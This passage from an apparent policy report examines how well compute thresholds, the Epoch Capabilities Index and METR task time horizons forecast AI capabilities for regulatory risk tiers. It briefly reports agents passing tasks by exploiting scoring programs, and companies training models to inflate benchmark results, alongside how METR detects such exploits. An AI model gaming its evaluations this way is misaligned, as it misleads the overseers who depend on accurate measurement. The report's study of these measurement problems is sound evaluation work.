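Kumar and Manning first project the total compute used for AI, then divide it between training and other uses, and then spread the training share over models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The growth rate of the total is partly a judgement call. Historical data suggested 6.3-fold growth a year, and a detailed analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the chip-supply figure three times the weight of the historical one, which produced 4.1-fold.

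Later evidence suggests that the forecast could be too low or too high. The supply analysis assumed that the stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, but Emberson's figure is 3.3-fold, which would mean more large models. On the other hand, Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models below 10^26 FLOP, so companies may have less reason to pass that threshold than the forecast assumes. Those models also cast doubt on any count based on outside estimates, including the starting figures for April 2025, because a model estimated at 2 × 10^26 FLOP may be below the threshold.

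A relative threshold would be more stable. Kumar and Manning expect a median of only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. A relative threshold would also fit the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities better than the fixed one. Anthropic wants regulators elsewhere to use a lower fixed threshold. According to 凤凰网, it has recommended 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, after calling 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53.

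### Why training compute says less about capability

Most training compute used to go to pretraining, which improves smoothly with compute. Companies now add substantial reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures for four OpenAI models from Kaplan's comparison. Lower loss is better, and the capability index is one Anthropic uses.

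| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Operations used for reinforcement learning count towards training compute, but they raise capability at a different rate from operations used for pretraining, so a single slope k no longer fits both. GPT-4.5 clearly has the best pretraining of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3, which are reasoning models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

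A model can also perform better by computing for longer when someone uses it, which doesn't increase its training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the best models get 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year because they are larger and reason for longer, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Chip counts understate the capacity for this extra computation. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

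Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, can make the small model far more capable than its own training compute suggests. The small model may therefore stay below a legal compute threshold that a less capable model exceeds.

Forecasters still have good reason to rely on compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute for training and running models is fundamentally what allows capabilities to advance, though better algorithms and data also matter. Physical inputs are also easier to observe and slower to change than anything else in the forecast. A new training method can raise scores from one release to the next, whereas a data centre takes a long time to build and is visible from space during construction. A provider can therefore forecast the industry's computing power a year ahead with some confidence.

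To predict capabilities from the total supply of compute, forecasters must know how much of it companies will use for training, which outsiders cannot see from satellite images or chip sales. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. If Anthropic's competitors published theirs too, forecasters could replace one of their weakest assumptions with data.

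## What does the trend in combined benchmark scores predict?

Since September 2024, the best AI models have gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Extending this trend is reasonable for about six months. Over a full year, the forecast depends heavily on which curve the forecaster fits, and the past data do not determine which curve to use.

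### Why single benchmarks forecast badly

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-curve. Scores stay near zero while the test is too hard for every model, climb steeply once the best models can do part of it, and flatten when they can do nearly all of it.

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar game-like environments. Humans could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

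A forecaster in March could only extend a flat line near zero, which would have missed the jump. A straight line through the March and November results is no better, because it reaches 100% around the end of February 2027 and 140% by July.

At the top of the curve, the test saturates and strong models all get about the same score. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, this tends to happen within one to three years, so no single test provides a long series of scores to extrapolate.

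### Putting different tests on one scale

In an index, a harder test can take over when an easier one saturates. The usual way to combine the tests is item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker and b is the difficulty of the question. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how quickly that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

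Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. Model B scores 73% on the hard test and never took the easy one. If a is 1 for both tests, the formula becomes θ − b = ln(P/(1 − P)), which is about 1 for a score of 73% and about −2 for 12%. Model A is therefore 1 unit above the easy test and 2 units below the hard one, so the hard test is 3 units harder. Model B is 1 unit above the hard test. With the easy test at 0, model A is at 1, the hard test at 3 and model B at 4. The formula predicts that model B would score about 98% on the easy test.

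If a were 2 for the hard test, the same scores would put the models only 1.5 units apart. Two models are not enough to tell which value of a is right, so the method needs scores from many models that have taken overlapping sets of tests.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ECI applies this formula to a model's overall score on each benchmark, not to single questions. The calculation estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and discrimination together. It uses no release dates or compute figures, so the index has no built-in trend over time. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index.

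Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but differ in discrimination. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two similar models near its difficulty level, but it saturates sooner.

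An index also becomes less precise when its hardest tests saturate. Using a simplified model, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, fixes an AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, whereas a score of 95% fixes it only to within 4. The newest AI models are therefore the hardest to score precisely unless somebody keeps writing harder tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in July.

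### What the Bayesian revision changed

Epoch AI used to estimate the uncertainty of its scores by recalculating them on resampled data. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaced this with a method that calculates how probable each possible value of an AI model's capability is. If the statistical model is right, the published range now has a 90% probability of containing the AI model's ECI.

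Using the new method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The scores of models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about 1 point on average.

The ranges leave out some of the uncertainty about the method. The new calculation cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Taken alone, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI would put a model 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% would put it 22 points above. A model's other scores dampen the effect, but Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement values still influences the index.

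### The frontier trend

Epoch AI fits one straight line to non-reasoning models and another to reasoning models, using only models that set a record for their type on release. The 10 non-reasoning models run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and their line rises by 6 points a year. The 13 reasoning models run from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and their line rises by 14 points a year.

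The reasoning line also starts almost five points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extending the old line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

The exact date of this structural break is uncertain, because Epoch AI's earlier analysis put it around April 2024, months before the first reasoning model. That analysis assumed a single break point, although Ho and colleagues caution that a real acceleration may be more gradual.

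For 12 November 2026, the reasoning line gives an ECI of 168.0. The 90% prediction interval for a new record-setting model is 164.5 to 174.1, which spans about eight months of progress. The interval extends about 6 points above the line and 3.5 below, so a provider should allow for a larger error on the high side.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. That score is at the very top of the interval. The trend line does not reach 174 until April 2027, so the model arrived about five months ahead of the trend.

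Bogaart and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 is a single data point, and one new model in twenty should land above the interval even if progress has not sped up again. The comparison also mixes two methods, because Epoch AI fitted the line to scores from 1 September, before the Bayesian revision. A shift of one point would move Fable 5.2 clearly inside or outside the interval.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models top the ECI. A place in the top two requires roughly GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 or more, and the trend line is at 168.2, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably also on or above the line. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks it second to Fable 5.2 on a separate combined index, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, though those points are on a different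 scale.

### Which curve fits best?

A curve that fits past data closely may still predict badly, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. In the formulas below, y is the capability metric, t is time, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
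| Global linear | y = a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new rate with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of rate, at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | Slowly increasing gains |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Gains that grow by a fixed amount each year |
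| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Increasing gains, at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | Gains that grow by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI applied them to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on the second version of WeirdML. The last two are custom indices, built by applying item response theory to individual questions.

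Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far the predictions missed the later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon because that is long enough to count as forecasting and short enough for the limited data.

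They also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by carrying the latest record forward and the other by drawing a straight line to the next record. Drawing the line prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The overall conclusions were the same in all four versions.

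Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, and a split between reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across them. In that split, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on each individual metric, several other accelerating curves also performed well. Epoch AI tested the rankings by removing single observations or blocks of data and checking whether another curve then ranked first. The leading curves performed too similarly to determine a growth rate from the data.

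The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have drawn its second line in June 2024, before any reasoning model had been released. Its success is good evidence that something changed that year, but weaker evidence that a forecaster using this method would have predicted the change.

Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The series also contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in the trend could be hard to detect.

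### What the choice of curve does to a 12-month forecast

The size of the problem is visible in the record scores themselves. Between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, 18 models set an overall ECI record in the data that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Least-squares fits of a global line and a quadratic to those 18 scores, alongside the published reasoning line, give these forecasts:

| Curve | ECI on 9 November 2026 | ECI on 9 June 2027 |
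|---|---|---|
| Global linear | 167 | 175 |
| Line for reasoning models | 168 | 176 |
| Quadratic | 173 | 188 |

The two straight lines give nearly the same forecast for June 2027, 12 months after the last score in the fit, because the jump in 2024 makes the global line steeper. Next year's forecast therefore depends less on whether progress sped up in 2024 than on whether it is still speeding up. By June 2027, the quadratic is 12 points above the reasoning line, or about ten months of progress at the current rate.

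If a provider had found that one of its risk tiers corresponds to an ECI of 176, the forecast date for reaching that tier would be June 2027 on the reasoning line and December 2026 on the quadratic. The published prediction interval does not account for this difference because it assumes a straight line.

Fable 5.2's score of 174 is closest to the quadratic curve's forecast. That is a reason to take the steeper curve seriously, but one model isn't enough to show which curve is right, and the quadratic is nearly 2 points too high for Claude Fable 5, the last model in the fit. A hyperbolic curve is even harder to use because it gives no forecast beyond the date when it becomes infinite.

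The Code's check of the Framework covers the next 12 months, twice the main forecast horizon in Epoch AI's comparison. A provider that relies on the reasoning line for this check should at least report the forecast from an accelerating curve.

### Objections to the index

Companies can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI acknowledges this and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more aggressively. Developers may also report only their best results. To limit that bias, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, but independent testing does not help if a company has trained its model for the test.

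As with errors in compute estimates, a constant bias would not affect the trend. But if targeted training has increased since 2024, some of the 14-point annual increase reflects better preparation for tests.

A model can have a record ECI and still do unsatisfactory work on ordinary office tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment from November in which Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on 11 tasks drawn from work at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, so the models could not yet automate the work.

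The evidence for acceleration comes mostly from mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI concedes that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. Computers can check answers in these two fields, which makes reinforcement learning easier to apply. Because the three accelerating metrics overlap in subject matter, they are also not independent evidence of acceleration.

A combined score can hide differences even between maths and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for maths and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but got 167 points for software engineering. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity partly to show such differences, but these indices are based on fewer tests than the combined score.

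*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, splits capability into abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did, and its forecasts differed by skill. The best models had already passed every human comparison group on scientific knowledge, but were forecast to reach a domain expert's level on abstract puzzles only in spring 2027.

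The extra detail is harder to support with the available data than a single, cruder index. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the researchers had to add assumptions, for instance that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecast dates by months or years.

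Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's past score can also change even if nobody has tested it again. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and Bogaart and colleagues later gave it 169, a difference of about two and a half months of progress. Such revisions are normal when later tests provide more information about earlier ones, but a provider that compares a new score with a trend fitted to an old version of the data can mistake a revision for progress.

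The last objection is that ECI points have no natural unit. Epoch AI agrees that a score means nothing by itself, but argues that differences between models and changes in the slope are meaningful. A gain of 10 points is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

That assumes that scores on all benchmarks follow S-curves that differ only in position and steepness. If harder tests have systematically different curves, the models could stay in the same order while the distances between them changed, and a trend that looks straight could actually be curved. The difference between 6 and 14 points a year is too large to be explained by small errors of this sort, but a change from 14 to 16 could be.

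A provider can convert ECI points into benchmark scores or time horizons. At an ECI of 174, the formula predicts a score of about 91% on WeirdML and nearly 100% on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that relationship still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* prefers the ECI to time horizons as a measure of general capability because it draws on more varied data, but concedes that its scale is harder to interpret. A provider that forecasts in ECI points has to convert them before it can apply its risk tiers, and the conversion adds its own error to that of the trend.

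## How precise is the trend in task time horizons?

Unlike ECI points, METR's time horizons have a natural unit, hours of human work, so a provider can compare them with a risk tier more easily. They clearly show that the tasks AI agents can complete have been getting exponentially longer, but the rate of growth is much less certain. Extending METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, by one year gives a time horizon of anywhere from 10 to 211 hours.

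### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

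An AI agent (a model plus software that gives it tools) then attempts each task about six times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The fit yields two numbers for each model. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and β is the steepness of the curve. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

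t₈₀ = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and its figures imply a β of roughly 0.6. The 80% horizon is then only about 1.2 hours. The curve is so shallow that the predicted success rate is still 40% for 24-hour tasks and 30% for 48-hour tasks, although the suite contains no task longer than 30 hours.

The 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon, because both come from the same curve. METR (2026) points out that doing better on hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, since this changes the slope of the whole curve.

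METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. It then fits an exponential trend to the horizons of record-setting models to get the doubling time.

### What the number does not mean

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours.

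A model with a 12-hour time horizon may succeed consistently on some 12-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore cannot count on a second attempt to fix a failure.

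The human times measure how long a task takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often be faster, so an agent with an 8-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what that employee does in a day. A set of a thousand one-hour maths problems also does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones, but its whole suite has 228 tasks.

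### How new tasks changed the trend

METR's estimate of a seven-month doubling time dates from March 2025. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. These are the doubling times on both suites, with 95% intervals where METR gives them:

| Models in the trend | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
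| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimates of the trend since 2019 agree partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting those models. For later periods, the new estimates show faster progress than the old ones, even though the models had not changed.

The time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes on the old task suite to 3.6 on the new one, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Over the 21 months between these two models, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old suite, doubling every 5.2 months, and 59-fold on the new suite, doubling every 3.6 months.

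METR changed its testing software at the same time, but that explains little. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, and each model's horizon differed by at most three minutes between the two. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is less reassuring than it seems. The interval describes the results METR might get with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so one would expect a smaller change.

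The data are weakest for the longest tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that systematic errors in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long tasks strongly affect the horizons of recent models but hardly affect those of older ones, so such errors would not cancel out of the trend.

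### What this means for a 12-month forecast

On the new suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Combining the three doubling times with the middle and both ends of the interval gives these horizons a year later:

| Doubling time | Starting at 170 minutes | Starting at 320 minutes | Starting at 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 10 hours | 19 hours | 44 hours |
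| 131 days | 20 hours | 37 hours | 84 hours |
| 89 days | 49 hours | 93 hours | 211 hours |

The choice of period alone changes the forecast almost fivefold, from 19 to 93 hours. Adding the uncertainty about the starting point widens the range to between 10 and 211 hours.

That range combines extreme values, and its three doubling times are different estimates of the trend rather than the ends of an interval, so it is not a 95% prediction interval. If a provider accepts the trend since 2023 and treats the errors in its slope and starting point as independent, the range is about 18 to 93 hours. This narrower range still leaves out the scatter of individual models around the trend, and the errors are not really independent because both estimates use the same tasks.

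The effect on when the trend reaches a risk tier is just as large. If a tier begins at 16 hours, the figures in the table imply that the trend reaches it between five weeks and 16 months after Claude Opus 4.5. A provider could use the central estimate of about seven months to plan when to start work on safeguards, but not to show that the trend is still safely below the tier.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that growth is exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But METR accepts there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything a person can would have no finite time horizon. It is hard to tell from the existing data when that faster growth would start.

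### Why the best models are the hardest to measure

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the model's time horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for that model's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Reacting to the estimate, METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy," as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI.

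In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Near this limit, the result also depends on statistical choices. Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty for steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models got horizons that were too long. Correcting the mistake reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from before the correction, and a 20% cut would lower the table's central forecast from 37 hours to about 30.

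Failures on easy tasks can distort the curve in the same way. As an experiment, METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results, because the curve became steeper without the easy failures.

METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
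|---|---|
| Different curves | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 25–40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, with great uncertainty |

METR considers the result for private tasks more likely to show how much a few tasks can matter than to show that Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on the public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and the difference came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation tasks, a type of work the model generally does well.

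The correction for noise accounts for errors in the estimated task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated, so solving them raises a model's measured time horizon too much.

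These errors look smaller when converted to months. Shortening a horizon by 36% removes 0.64 doublings, or just under three months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. This matters less to a forecast of when a model will cross a tier than the choice between doubling times of 89 and 196 days.

Agents can also pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR looks for these exploits with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers rescore runs where necessary. The model's estimated horizon will be too long if METR misses an exploit, but may be too short if METR counts the exploit as a failure, because the agent might have completed the task without it. Either error matters most for the strongest models, whose horizons depend on few tasks.

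After the May update, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon estimate. METR has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it is confident in, so a gap in the series is not evidence that progress has paused.

### METR's new tasks

METR extended the measure in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evidence on skills that could speed up AI research. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

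Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length still doubles about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is close to the 37 hours that the trend since 2023 predicts for a year after Claude Opus 4.5. However, METR measured the two models on different tasks, and the predicted range of 10 to 211 hours would have included almost any plausible result.

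A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, so the trend would reach about 400 hours by November 2027. METR already found it very expensive to build tasks and time people on them when most tasks took less than a day. To time one person on a 400-hour task, it would have to pay for ten weeks of work, and the person might still fail.

Longer tasks also involve different kinds of work. Most projects that take people months involve collaboration, but all the tasks in METR's earlier suite are self-contained. METR had no tasks in which an agent repeatedly consults a person, so it could not determine whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback while working. Different assumptions about collaborative tasks could produce quite different trends.

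METR's newer tests of judgement do not measure performance in hours. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nevertheless rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. A provider can use the results as a warning that a longer time horizon does not imply equally good judgement, but cannot use them to forecast when models will reach a given level of judgement.

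### Other kinds of work

Time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Cybersecurity tasks have their own trend.

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the time horizons differ in length. If the horizon for visual computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and both double every 131 days, visual computer use is about two years behind. A provider that applied the software horizon to a risk involving such work would therefore expect the danger far too early. If visual computer use then improved faster than software, a forecast that assumed a fixed delay would predict the danger too late.

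Even within software, the time a task takes a human does not always predict how difficult it is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI observed that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. The price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved, and METR's researcher could not explain the result.

Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks in METR's original study. Real work often has unclear goals or depends on knowledge nobody has written down. In a later study, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A program may pass all its tests and still need more work before anyone can use it.

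### The critics and METR's answers

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that its sample of human testers is small and biased towards METR's peers. METR largely concedes the point about realism. It also acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than its testers, and that different conventions for calculating human times could change the horizons by more than 25%. But it considers consistency more important, since a constant bias would not change the doubling time.

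An independent analysis mostly supports that defence. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty about human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

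METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowers the horizons, so the published figures are not obviously too high. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. In that case, the hard tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time itself would be wrong.

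*How to game the METR plot* objects that the original suite had very few tasks of one to four hours and that many of these were cybersecurity contests. A company could train its model for such contests and raise the model's time horizon without improving it much at other work. The post also questions the use of a logistic curve. A METR employee replied that many other curves produce the same exponential trend. That answers the objection to the curve but not the one to the tasks, and the January revision showed how much the choice of tasks matters.

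Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

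This could make recent progress look too fast. On METR's new suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes, so models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 include this period, and a provider that extends them assumes that later doublings will be just as easy. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is longer than the 89 days since 2024 but doesn't indicate a sharp slowdown.

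*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises the objection with the greatest practical consequences. It compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the horizon in OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes.

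Naam converted ECI scores to get these extrapolated horizons, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and METR expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude across valuable work. There is therefore little dispute that the headline figure overstates what agents can do in an ordinary workplace.

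At 131 days per doubling, a constant 33-fold gap would delay agents' ability to do this kind of real work by nearly two years. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, METR's doubling time is too short for this kind of work, and adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a separate trend, but a provider can track the same figure in its own records to see whether the gap is growing.

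## How accurate have past forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. They erred most in forecasts several years ahead, but models also exceeded some predictions for the end of the same year within weeks of the forecast. People who already expected rapid progress did better, though some of them expected too much. Forecasts of AI's effects outside tests have also been wrong, some too high and others too low.

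### How to score a forecast

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, ran a survey on how AI would progress in 2025. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. Some of its questions resemble the forecast of a tier-crossing date, because they were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.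 All three ratings rose, so the scores are:

- Cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- Autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12
- Weapons: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

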